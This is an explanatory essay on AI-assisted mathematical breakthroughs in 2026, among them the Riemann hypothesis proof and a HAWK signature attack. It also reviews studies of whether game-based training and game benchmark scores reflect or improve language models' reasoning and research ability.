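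In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample showing that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions, as Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* describes. The conjecture concerns maps that turn one list of numbers into another using polynomials. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant describes how much such a map stretches space around each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, some polynomial map undoes the original. For example, the map (x, y) → (x + y², y) has determinant 1 everywhere, and (x, y) → (x − y², y) undoes it.

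Anyone can check such a counterexample by calculating the determinant and confirming that two different inputs give the same output. Tao noted in a post that month that it was extremely quick to verify but that brute force was highly unlikely to have found it. Solutions to AlphaTensor's problem were also quick to verify but hard to find by brute force. Quick verification helps with such problems only if a system can propose good candidates, and it is unknown what enabled Claude to propose this one.

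In September, an internal OpenAI model proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can break down. Zador explains in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that an outside force can drive the fluid's speed to infinity within a finite time. Rumours about the proof's origins had circulated before the announcement, and OpenAI denied all the allegations, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. A correct proof does not show who came up with the ideas behind it. Alpöge and a collaborator, who used language models to prove similar breakdowns for other fluid equations, credited the basic idea to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians who had been working on it for years.

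### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and a standard formula estimates 78,628, which is too high by 130. If the hypothesis is true, the error for numbers up to x is never more than √x × ln(x)/(8π) once x is above 2,657. For one million, this comes to about 550. The size of the error depends on the zeros of a function called zeta, and mathematicians usually state the hypothesis as the claim that all the zeros that matter lie on a single line.

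AI systems reached the proof through several partial results. An Anthropic employee asked an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. In October an AI proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that keeps the zeros at least a fixed distance from the line with real part 1, where they would make the distribution of primes most irregular. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts had worked through this proof, unlike other recent AI proofs.

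On November 20, Alpöge released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his account of how they divided the work in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. His timeline begins with an OpenAI announcement on October 6 and ends with the proof on November 16, so OpenAI's published result seems to have helped Anthropic's model within six weeks.

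They started from a method that the mathematician Sergei Stepanov had used on a related problem, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. He constructed a polynomial that is zero many times over at every solution he wanted to count. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution accounts for ten of them, there are at most 100 solutions. The method is hard to apply to whole numbers because they have no obvious equivalent of being zero many times over.

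Alpöge says that he and Claude were combining two ideas from a simplified setting, one of them new, at his direction, and that he guided Claude to the right analogous situation. Claude then went far ahead of him. They replaced repeated zeros with a chain of operations called theta lifts, each of which turns one highly symmetrical function into another. For a weighted count of the primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain √X steps long, which amazed Alpöge. An expert chose the problem and supplied part of the strategy, but by his account Claude contributed some of the decisive mathematics as well as the labour.

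The proof takes up 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers checked it within a day. They confirmed that the formal statement was the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiled, and that the theorem it proved matched the statement exactly. Several independently written programs then checked the logic. Two of these programs come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists 175,187 separate modules, all of which passed.

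None of this helps anyone understand the argument. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that Alpöge released the code without a formal paper, and that the proof he created with Claude ran to more than 250,000 pages. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". The Lean check settled whether the result was correct, but people still have to find out which ideas in the proof are important.

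### An operator and a signature scheme

Claude's answer to the invariant subspace problem, which Anthropic released on December 2, is much shorter. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) begins with complex spaces that have finitely many dimensions, where any linear transformation keeps at least one line in place, though it may stretch or rotate the points along it. Mathematicians use these fixed pieces, called invariant subspaces, to break a complicated transformation into simpler ones.

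With infinitely many dimensions there may be no such line. For example, shifting an infinite list of numbers one place to the right and putting a 0 at the front keeps no line in place, but it keeps a larger piece in place, the set of all lists that begin with 0. The open problem was whether every well-behaved transformation of this kind of space, called a Hilbert space, keeps some piece in place other than the zero point and the whole space. Claude constructed a well-behaved transformation that keeps no other piece in place.

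*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) credits the result to an internal Claude research model and says that Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed it and improved the presentation. The Lean files have 3,753 lines, and three independent checkers accepted them. The auditors also confirmed that the formal statement concerned Hilbert spaces, since Per Enflo and Charles Read had already found counterexamples in a broader class of spaces in the 1980s. When the auditors changed the statement to a version known to be false, Lean rejected the proof. Within days, the mathematician Cătălin Badea published a step-by-step explanation of the construction, so people can already follow this result, which they can't yet do with the Riemann proof.

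Claude's attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, looks more like a contest, because a cryptographer designs a scheme and others try to break it. But HAWK did not change during the attack, so Claude had to solve a fixed mathematical problem rather than outwit an adapting opponent. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that would resist quantum computers, and had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength, which is measured in bits. Halving a strength of 128 bits would reduce the work of an attack from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after the announcement.

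Claude worked for 60 hours, at an estimated cost of $100,000. Willison (2026) says the main human interventions were to encourage it not to give up. But the prompts he reproduces also held the model to a demanding goal. The researcher told it that models tend not to try such problems because they assume they are impossible, refused to let it switch to other targets, and insisted that it "find something that worth publishing". Such prompts can matter even if they contain no cryptographic ideas, because without them the model might have settled for an easier problem or stopped.

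### Which ingredients recur

The table shows which ingredients of AlphaZero's success were involved in each result, and whether training on human text, which AlphaZero did not use, was also involved. "Unknown" means the developer does not appear to have disclosed the method.

| Result | Opponent in the task | Self-play | Tree search | Reward from a verifier | Pretraining on human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
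| AlphaTensor | No | No, it played alone | Yes | Yes | No |
| AlphaProof | No | No, it practised alone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaFold 2 | No | No | No | No, it learned from measured structures | No |
| AlphaEvolve | No | No | No, an evolutionary search | Scores chose programs but did not retrain the model | Yes |
| Olympiad gold, Google and OpenAI | No | Unknown | Unknown | Reinforcement learning, with details unknown | Yes |
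| Unit distance conjecture | No | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Yes |
| Jacobian counterexample | No | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Yes |
| Navier–Stokes breakdown | No | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Yes |
| Riemann hypothesis | No | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Yes |
| Invariant subspace problem | No | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Yes |
| Attack on HAWK | No, a fixed target | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Yes |

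Pretraining on human text is the most common ingredient in these results. It teaches a system the concepts of a field and lets it read problems and write answers, so nobody has to design a new set of moves for each problem. For example, the same family of Claude models worked on prime numbers, infinite-dimensional spaces and digital signatures.

Reliable checking is nearly as common, but its role is easy to misread. AlphaProof used the results of Lean's proof checks as a reward during training, and AlphaEvolve used scores to choose which programs to build on. In the Riemann case, outsiders ran their checks after the proof was complete. A proof that passes Lean is correct, but this doesn't show that the model was trained with rewards from a verifier. Such rewards probably contributed, since they were so important in training R1 and other reasoning models, but we don't know how much.

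Only AlphaTensor and AlphaProof definitely used tree search, but some commentators also compare the newer results to game playing. Zador, a neuroscientist, likens Claude's approach to the Riemann hypothesis to Deep Blue's brute-force search at chess, except that Claude could look across every field of mathematics at once. He mapped five machine-checked proofs onto 35 fields, and the Riemann proof drew on the most fields. Its steps covered the equivalent of 12 equally used fields, and 29% of the links between steps joined different fields. But this mapping measures the breadth of the finished proof, not how Claude found it. A model that had read widely and made a few good guesses could produce an equally broad proof without brute-force search.

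Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, instead compares the proof with AlphaGo's Move 37, which commentators first took for a mistake but which later helped win the game. Alpöge was astonished by the √X chain, so the comparison is a good description of how the result felt. It is not evidence that the two systems are related, because very different kinds of system can produce surprising ideas.

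The table also contains only successes. Gómez-Serrano's team reported the eight problems on which AlphaEvolve fell short, but it is unknown how many other problems OpenAI and Anthropic gave their models, so nobody can calculate a success rate for the rest of the table. Because some entries are unknown, Hassabis could also be more right than the public record suggests. He says the latest Gemini models use some techniques from AlphaGo and AlphaZero, but he doesn't name them. A laboratory could, for example, train one copy of a model to set problems for another, which would be a form of self-play even though solving the problems involves no opponent.

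## Does training on games make language models better reasoners?

The leading companies disclose little about how they train their models, but academic researchers have tested the effect of games on small language models that anyone can download. They train a model on games, then give it mathematics and science questions it did not practise. An improvement would support the weaker version of the system claim, that what a system learns from a game helps it elsewhere.

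### Three small games

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained models on three text-based two-player games: Tic-Tac-Toe, Kuhn Poker, and a negotiation game in which players trade resources they value differently.

Kuhn Poker, which has three cards, a jack, a queen and a king, shows what a model might learn from a game. Each player puts in one chip, receives one card and may bet one more chip. A player who holds the jack and faces a bet can't win, so calling loses two chips and folding loses only one. A player who holds the queen and faces a bet has to consider whether the opponent is bluffing. If p is the probability that the opponent is betting with the jack, calling gains 2p − 2(1 − p), or 4p − 2, chips on average. Folding always loses one chip, so calling is better when p is above 1/4. Listing the cases and comparing expected values is also a good way to solve many mathematical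 problems.

In SPIRAL, one model plays both sides and writes out its reasoning before each move. The winner's reward is 1 and the loser's is −1. As with R1, training compares each reward R with an average, but here the program keeps a separate running average b for each role in each game, to correct for any advantage that one side has:

A = R − b

If the first player at Tic-Tac-Toe averages 0.4 and the second averages −0.4, a win counts as 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second, whose position is harder. Without this correction, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning, and its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%.

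Liu and colleagues tested the models on eight benchmarks: six sets of mathematics problems, a set of graduate-level science questions called GPQA-Diamond, and MMLU-Pro, which covers many university subjects. Their main model was Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base, which has about four billion parameters. "Base" means that it has not had the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Training on the three games raised its average score from 34.0 to 44.5, and training on Kuhn Poker alone raised it to 43.4. Another copy, trained to imitate 25,000 of a larger Qwen model's wins at the same three games, reached only 39.7.

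It mattered that the opponent adapted. When the model practised against an opponent that moved at random, training collapsed. Against a fixed Gemini model, its win rate climbed from 0% to 62.5%, but its reasoning scores levelled off once it had found strategies that worked against that one opponent. In self-play, where the opponent improved along with it, the model always won about half its games. *MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a more extreme case, in which a model that learned Kuhn Poker against a fixed expert scored zero on every other game tested.

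An opponent is therefore useful as a source of well-matched practice, as it was for AlphaZero. But the skill that transfers need not be skill at beating someone. MARSHAL also used a simplified version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and training on it raised the average reasoning score slightly more than training on Kuhn Poker did. *Play to Generalize* (2025) describes ViGaL, which used two games to train a model that can read images. One was a contest between two snakes, but the other involved identifying how far an image had been rotated and had no opponent. Liu and colleagues cite ViGaL as an example of transfer from games to mathematics.

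### What might stop a skill from transferring

SPIRAL rewards everything a model wrote during a game it won, whether or not it would be useful anywhere else. *STRATAGEM* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) identifies two barriers to transfer from this kind of training. The first is "domain specificity", where the model may learn that a king beats a queen instead of learning to list cases and compare them. The second is "contextual stasis", which means that the rules and setting of a game stay the same throughout, whereas in a mathematical problem each intermediate result changes what remains to be solved.

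Their remedy was to have GPT-4 read the games and score the reasoning. One score, φ, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how abstract the reasoning is. The other, ψ, runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether it deepens and adapts from turn to turn. The training signal becomes

A′ = A × φ + 0.2 × ψ

A win worth 0.6, with φ at 0.5 and ψ at 1, counts as 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. If the model won with nothing but poker lore that it repeated every turn, φ would be 0 and ψ would be −1, so the win would count as −0.2 and training would discourage that way of playing.

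Feng and colleagues' method raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average on the same eight benchmarks from 33.1 to 43.3. When they reran SPIRAL with its published code, the average was only 37.5. Their method therefore looks much better than SPIRAL in their own comparison, but it scored below the 44.5 that Liu and colleagues originally reported for SPIRAL. On the AMC 2023 contest, the rerun did worse than the untrained model, while Liu and colleagues had found a gain of 19 points.

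Small tests probably account for part of this disagreement. Feng and colleagues report that their method raised the score on the 2024 AIME, a 30-problem American mathematics contest, from 10% to 20%, a gain of three problems. Liu and colleagues averaged 32 attempts at each AIME problem, which makes their figures steadier. It is also unclear how much of Stratagem's advantage over the rerun came from the games, since the added signal was GPT-4's assessment of good reasoning.

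### Hundreds of games written by a machine

In *GAMESMITH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to get more transfer by training on many more games. One language model designs a game and another writes the code, using a template that fixes how the game handles scores and hidden information. A third model writes its own version from the same rules. If the two versions ever produce different winners, the program discards the game. This added 26 games to SPIRAL's three, and changes to the games' rules, size and notation brought the total to 336 variants.

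The larger model, Qwen3-32B, first played the games against itself, and the smaller model learned to imitate its reasoning and moves (distillation). The smaller model then improved by self-play. It met each variant only a few times, so a running average for each one would have been an unreliable baseline. Li and colleagues instead combined the results of the other plays in the same batch with a prediction based on similar games. For example, if four other plays averaged 0.5 and the prediction was 0.1, the two had equal weight and the baseline was 0.3 before adjusting for the board position.

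The table gives average scores on 13 benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, logic and keeping track of objects. The three middle columns show results after distillation from the same larger model with the same amount of text.

| Model | Before training | Non-game problems | SPIRAL's three games | GameSmith's games | GameSmith's games, then self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.8 | 60.6 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
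| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 67.2 | 68.4 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 65.1 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 43.1 | 53.7 | 42.7 | 47.9 | 48.8 |

Training Qwen3-4B-Base to imitate a larger model's reasoning about GameSmith's games raised its score by 17.0 points, compared with 15.3 points for ordinary reasoning problems. Most of the improvement therefore came from imitating the reasoning, and it made little difference whether that reasoning was about games. Training on the same games and moves without the reasoning lowered the score to 28.8, far below where it started.

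Training on non-game problems was clearly better for Mistral-Nemo than training on SPIRAL's games, which made the model slightly worse overall. The comparison slightly favors the non-game data, because 43% of it was competition mathematics and Li and colleagues kept only solutions that reached the known answer. The games needed no answer key, so they may be most useful where people have run out of good problems.

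Self-play, the part of the process most like AlphaZero, added 0.3 to 2.8 points. With SPIRAL's original running averages, two of the four models scored slightly lower after self-play than after distillation.

The variety of games seems to matter more than the number of training examples. With the amount of training fixed, increasing the number of game families from 4 to 23 raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score from 59.1 to 63.5. With all 29 families, the score stopped rising after about 1,000 examples, each consisting of one player's side of a game.

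### Do the games teach or draw out?

A thousand examples of simple games is very little data for learning contest mathematics. Perhaps the model could already do most of the mathematics, and training on the games only got it to use that ability.

The best reason to take this seriously is an experiment without games. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics problems with rewards that ranged from correct to meaningless. Before this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an older Qwen model specialised in mathematics, scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems.

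| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the right format | 13.8 |

A coin toss contains no information about mathematics, so the ability must have been in the model already. Shao and colleagues trace it to the model's tendency to write Python code while reasoning, even though it could not run the code. The model wrote code in 65% of its answers before training and in more than 90% afterwards, and answers with code were much more likely to be right. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score to 64.4% without training.

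Their explanation of how random rewards can strengthen a model's habits depends on a limit on how far each update can move a word's probability, typically 20% of its previous value. A word with a probability of 0.9 can't reach the upper limit, since that would be more than 1, but it can reach the lower one. A rare word can reach both. Random increases and decreases therefore don't quite cancel, and the model drifts towards whatever it already tended to do.

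*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) disputes this account, arguing that the model had already seen the test problems. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Meta's Llama 3.1. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady gains. But *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that the contamination appears only in test sets such as MATH-500, not in the problems used for training. The review considers the question open, but notes that the competing studies agree that a benchmark older than the model can make any reward look useful.

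Whichever explanation is right, random rewards barely helped Llama models or the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, and sometimes made them worse. If games only draw out abilities a model already has, their effect should also depend heavily on the model. The next table compares the gains from self-play on games. The studies used different benchmarks, so only the rough size of each gain is comparable.

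| Model | Earlier training | Before | After | Gain | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Base model | 34.0 | 44.5 | 10.5 | SPIRAL |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Base model | 39.5 | 49.6 | 10.1 | SPIRAL |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | Base model, from Llama plus extra mathematics | 25.8 | 33.8 | 8.0 | SPIRAL |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Already an assistant | 23.9 | 25.9 | 2.0 | SPIRAL |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | Already trained to reason | 60.4 | 61.8 | 1.4 | SPIRAL |
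| Qwen3-4B | Already trained to reason | 60.7 | 62.8 | 2.1 | MARSHAL |
| Qwen3-4B-Base after distillation | Had imitated a larger model | 62.5 | 64.9 | 2.4 | GameSmith |

Base models gained eight to ten points, while models already trained to answer questions gained about two. Ordinary training had probably already brought out much of the reasoning ability that training on games would have. A ceiling on scores does not explain the small gain for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which still had plenty of room to improve.

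Octothinker's MMLU-Pro result suggests the same thing. Its score rose from 30.8% to 49.3% after game training, although Tic-Tac-Toe and poker contain no law or biology, which the test covers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a related model already trained as an assistant, scored 49.1% before playing any games.

Qwen3-4B-Base also struggled with the basics of play before it was trained on games. It won 17.5% of Tic-Tac-Toe games against a Gemini model, fewer than a program that moved at random. Its win rate at Pig Dice rose from 0.2% to 97.6% after training on Tic-Tac-Toe alone. A rise that large suggests that it had learned how to take part in a game and give a usable answer. The assistant version of the model already had an average win rate of 57.6% across six games, close to the 59.5% that the base model reached after training on all three SPIRAL games.

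Even the models' scores before training are uncertain. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that papers on reinforcement learning often overstate gains by measuring the original model badly, and that a trained model should at least beat the original when the original sees a few worked examples. Liu and colleagues measured Qwen3-4B-Base at 73.4% on MATH-500, and Feng and colleagues at 65.8%. This 7.6-point difference is larger than the 4.8 points SPIRAL's training added on the same test.

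MARSHAL's gain for a single model also comes mainly from one test, a set of algebra word problems called AQUA, where the score rose from 39.8% to 52.0%. Without AQUA, the average rose only from 64.2 to 64.6, and the score on GPQA-Diamond fell. Before game training, the same model had scored 80.7% on AQUA when copies of it debated the answer, so it could already solve more of these problems than it did alone. The debate results are more encouraging, since game training raised the average by 3.5 points and the models became less likely to ignore one another's arguments. Perhaps games teach a model something about working with others that tests taken alone don't measure.

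Some evidence suggests that games teach more than a willingness to answer. SPIRAL improved Octothinker, which is not a Qwen model, by 8.0 points. It also raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 6.2% to 13.3% on the 2025 AIME, the newest of its tests, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain all the gains. In GameSmith, a greater variety of games helped, which would not be expected if any practice were enough.

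Liu and colleagues also argue that the collapse against random opponents rules out an effect like the one Shao and colleagues found. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because a game against a random opponent still rewards good moves more often than bad ones. A closer test, which they do not appear to have tried, would be to let SPIRAL's model play itself as usual but decide the winner by coin toss. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proposes random-reward training to find out how much a model can improve without any feedback on whether it is right.

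My reading of these results would be that drawing out explains most of the gain, with some real learning on top.

### Chess is harder to learn

If training mostly strengthens what a model already knows, it should work poorly on a game the model barely understands. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this with chess. They trained two Qwen2.5 models and a Llama model on 19,200 positions from chess puzzles. A separate chess network scored each proposed move by the chance of winning after it, so that a fairly good move earned some reward.

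All the models levelled off at solving 25% to 30% of puzzles, whereas human experts solve 60% to 80%. Giving them a thousand examples of reasoning by OpenAI's o3 before the training did not help, and it made Llama worse. Hwang and colleagues then tested the original models' knowledge of the game. None of the models ever gave the correct resulting position when shown a position and up to five legal moves. The best model chose the better of two moves 53.7% of the time, which is hardly better than guessing.

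Hwang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning could not give models the chess knowledge they lacked, and suggest that it works well in mathematics because models have read so much mathematics. Queen, the Princeton chess model, fits this conclusion because it needed both a chess network and practice with basic questions about the board.

A model can learn some chess with more preparation. In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) first trained Qwen3-8B on conversations about chess and on reasoning from games between language models, then used reinforcement learning with Stockfish as the judge. When given a list of legal moves, the model rose from near the bottom of their rankings to the best of those that don't reason at length before answering. They also report improvements in coding, mathematics and logic. However, the training included reasoning from other models' games,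 so chess may account for only part of these improvements, as with games in GameSmith. None of the language models they tested, including o3, could beat a program that plays like an average amateur.

### What the tests measured

The models in SPIRAL, Stratagem, MARSHAL and GameSmith have about 4 to 12 billion parameters and are far weaker than the systems that proved the 2026 theorems. SPIRAL's main experiment ran for about 25 hours on eight processors. A larger model might learn more from richer games, but larger models have usually had extensive training in reasoning already, and models with that training gained least in these experiments.

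None of these studies measured research ability. Every benchmark consists of set questions with known answers. GPQA-Diamond comes closest to research in subject matter, because its questions are at graduate level, but a model only has to choose among four options. Stratagem also tested whether models could write short programs, and the score rose from 67.9% to 77.9%, but each problem specified exactly what the program should do.

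The tests therefore cover at most part of one step of research, working out what follows from given facts. They did not require a model to choose a problem, design an experiment or decide whether a surprising result was a discovery or a mistake. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on academic benchmarks, and Yuan and colleagues mention collaborative research only as a setting in which future models might train. A fairly easy next step would be to give a model and its game-trained copy the same open problem, one whose solutions are easy to check, such as finding a shorter sorting routine, and compare what they find.

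## Are the models that play games best also the best at research?

Practising games seems to do little for a language model that can already reason. The signal claim could still be true, because it means only that the models with the highest game scores also do the best research. Nobody has measured research ability across many models, so the closest evidence comes from benchmarks.

### How well one test predicts another

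Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, compared models' scores on 15 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, reasoning and other skills. For each pair of benchmarks it calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if both tests put the models in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. If n models took both tests, and d is the difference between a model's two ranks, the correlation is

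ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Suppose five models finish in the order A, B, C, D, E in mathematics and B, A, C, E, D in coding. Four of them differ by one place between the two rankings, so Σd² is 4 and Spearman's ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* reports a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, with 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A longer account by Epoch AI swaps the last two figures once and mentions 17 benchmarks at one point, but these look like slips because its other statements agree with the shorter one. A model's coding score is therefore almost as good a guide to its mathematical ability as a second mathematics test, and a game score might be nearly as good.

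The individual correlations are rough because some pairs of benchmarks may have had as few as five models in common. With five models, two unrelated tests would give a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time.

*LMGAME-BENCH* (2025) compares eight models' results on five games with their results on 20 established benchmarks. Scores on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, correlated closely with scores in mathematics and coding. Scores on Ace Attorney, a courtroom drama told mostly in text, correlated with scores on language tests.

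Eight models is a small sample, and the Sokoban result may depend only on whether a model reasons at length before answering. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick don't, and all three scored zero on Sokoban even when software described the board to them in words. The other five models do, and all of them scored above zero. Any task that benefits from lengthy reasoning would divide the models in much the same way. *LLM Chess* (2025) also reports a clear separation between reasoning and non-reasoning models in games against a weak opponent.

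The same research team then trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on a simplified Sokoban. Its score on the game rose from 11.3% to 24.2%, and its score on an online shopping task rose from 7.0% to 19.1%. But its score on school mathematics fell from 89.5% to 89.0%, and its score on writing database queries fell from 25.0% to 17.5%. A high starting score could explain the lack of improvement in mathematics, but not in database queries. Sokoban scores can therefore correlate with mathematics and coding scores across models, even though training this model on Sokoban improved neither.

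In 2026 an amateur analyst used Epoch's data to sort 27 benchmarks into groups, treating two benchmarks as similar if the same models did unusually well or badly on both. Chess puzzles fell into the same group as tests of agentic work, in which a model carries out a task over many steps, such as fixing software or operating a computer through typed commands. FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, fell into a different group. If that is right, chess puzzles are a better guide to a model's agentic work than to its research mathematics. But the analyst called the analysis a rough first pass, and many pairs of benchmarks had only a few models in common.

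### Newer models are better at nearly everything

Correlations like these can be high just because the models come from different years. Suppose three models from 2023 and three from 2026 take a chess test and a mathematics test. Every 2026 model beats every 2023 model on both, but within each year the mathematics ranking is the reverse of the chess ranking. The rank differences across all six models are 2, 0, 2, 2, 0 and 2. Their squares sum to 16, so Spearman's ρ is 1 − 96/210, or about 0.54. Despite this positive correlation, a forecaster who used the chess scores to pick the 2026 model that is best at mathematics would pick the worst one.

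Epoch acknowledges the problem. One of its benchmarks, which measures how long a task a model can complete, covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

Two studies have tried to remove the trend. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, analysed 19 models' scores on five benchmarks. A single dimension accounted for 90% of the variation. Krakauer then calculated how far each score was above or below what the model's release date would predict, and repeated the analysis on those differences. A single dimension still accounted for 77%, and all ten correlations between the benchmarks remained positive.

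*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used a larger sample of 96 model configurations, counting the same model separately under different reasoning settings. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor behind 12 benchmarks. Adjusting for release date reduced that factor's share of the benchmarks' shared variation from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the uncertainty is large enough that the true reduction could be zero or more than twice as big.

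So time explains some of the agreement between benchmarks, but probably not most of it. Models released in the same month still tend to be good at many things or mediocre at many things. Zhu points out that newer models really are more capable, so the trend is not entirely a distortion.

However, the agreement may be weakening. Across four benchmarks, Krakauer found that one dimension accounted for 92% of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards, when companies began to sell models specialised in reasoning. The second figure comes from only four models, so more data is needed to tell whether the agreement has weakened.

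### What a game score adds

None of these correlations shows that a forecaster needs game scores to predict research ability. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. A game score is useful to a forecaster only if it improves on a prediction made from this general capability factor alone.

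A partial correlation estimates how closely two scores would go together among models with the same general capability. If x is the game score, y the research score and g general capability, it is

r(xy, given g) = (r_xy − r_xg × r_yg) / √((1 − r_xg²)(1 − r_yg²))

Suppose scores on the game and the research test correlate at 0.73, Epoch's median, and each correlates at 0.85 with general capability. The partial correlation is then (0.73 − 0.85²) / (1 − 0.85²), or about 0.03. The game score alone would account for 53% of the variation in research scores (0.73²), but for less than 0.1% of the variation that general capability leaves unexplained.

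The 0.85 is an assumption, and the answer is very sensitive to it:

| Correlation of each test with general capability | Correlation left between the two tests |
|---|---|
| 0.81 | 0.21 |
| 0.85 | 0.03 |
| 0.90 | −0.42 |

All three values are plausible. Kearns's *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) cites an earlier study in which benchmarks had an average loading of 0.81 on a general factor, which is roughly their correlation with it. Epoch found a median correlation of 0.90 between individual benchmarks and its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, but this is somewhat inflated because each benchmark helps determine the index. The example shows that a correlation of 0.73 is possible even if a game adds nothing, but not whether a particular game adds anything.

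Zhu ran a better test by hiding one benchmark at a time and trying to predict its scores from the other eleven. For the four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work, a simple average of the other scores accounted for 77% of the variation. Describing each model with three factors instead of one average raised this to 81%, although the advantage disappeared with a different family of prediction methods. General capability explained most of the variation, but each model's mix of strengths and weaknesses seems to have added a little.

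None of Zhu's 12 benchmarks was a game, and no one appears to have run the same test using games and other benchmarks to predict hidden research results. Anyone who uses Epoch's index to measure general capability in such a test will first have to remove the games from it, because its 59 inputs already include Epoch's own chess puzzles.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, written after the release of Gemini 3 in late 2025, describes a second, much weaker dimension that remains in benchmark scores once general capability is taken out. Models high on it were good at agentic tasks but weak at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five were all versions of Claude. Building factories in the video game Factorio counted towards it, while the hardest tier of FrontierMath counted against it. Any second dimension has some tests on each side, so a split alone is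 not evidence of anything, but this one put a game and research-level mathematics on opposite sides. The dimension was only borderline significant.

The same article describes two possible worlds that could explain why general capability dominates the scores. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world. The author thought the Claude pattern was slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding and its models had not also become exceptional at mathematics.

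By November 2026, Claude had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so its weakness in mathematics did not last. Anthropic may have invested more in mathematics, as we would expect if a model's skills depend mostly on what its developer works on. Or Claude's general ability may have caught up, as we would expect if those skills depend mostly on general ability.

A surprising jump in chess skill would give a forecaster reason to expect better research in a deep world, but in a contingent world it might only mean that a company had started training its models on chess.

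### How well do language models play chess?

Chess offers the most data on individual models, and the results are strange. One hobbyist ranking has models play each other and several chess programs of known strength, on the Lichess rating scale. These were some of its ratings in November 2026:

| Model | Released | Rating | Games | Moves legal at first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 2026 | 2243 | 13 | 99.8% |
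| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 1996 | 61 | 99.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 1867 | 11 | 98.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | September 2023 | 1643 | 118 | 99.6% |
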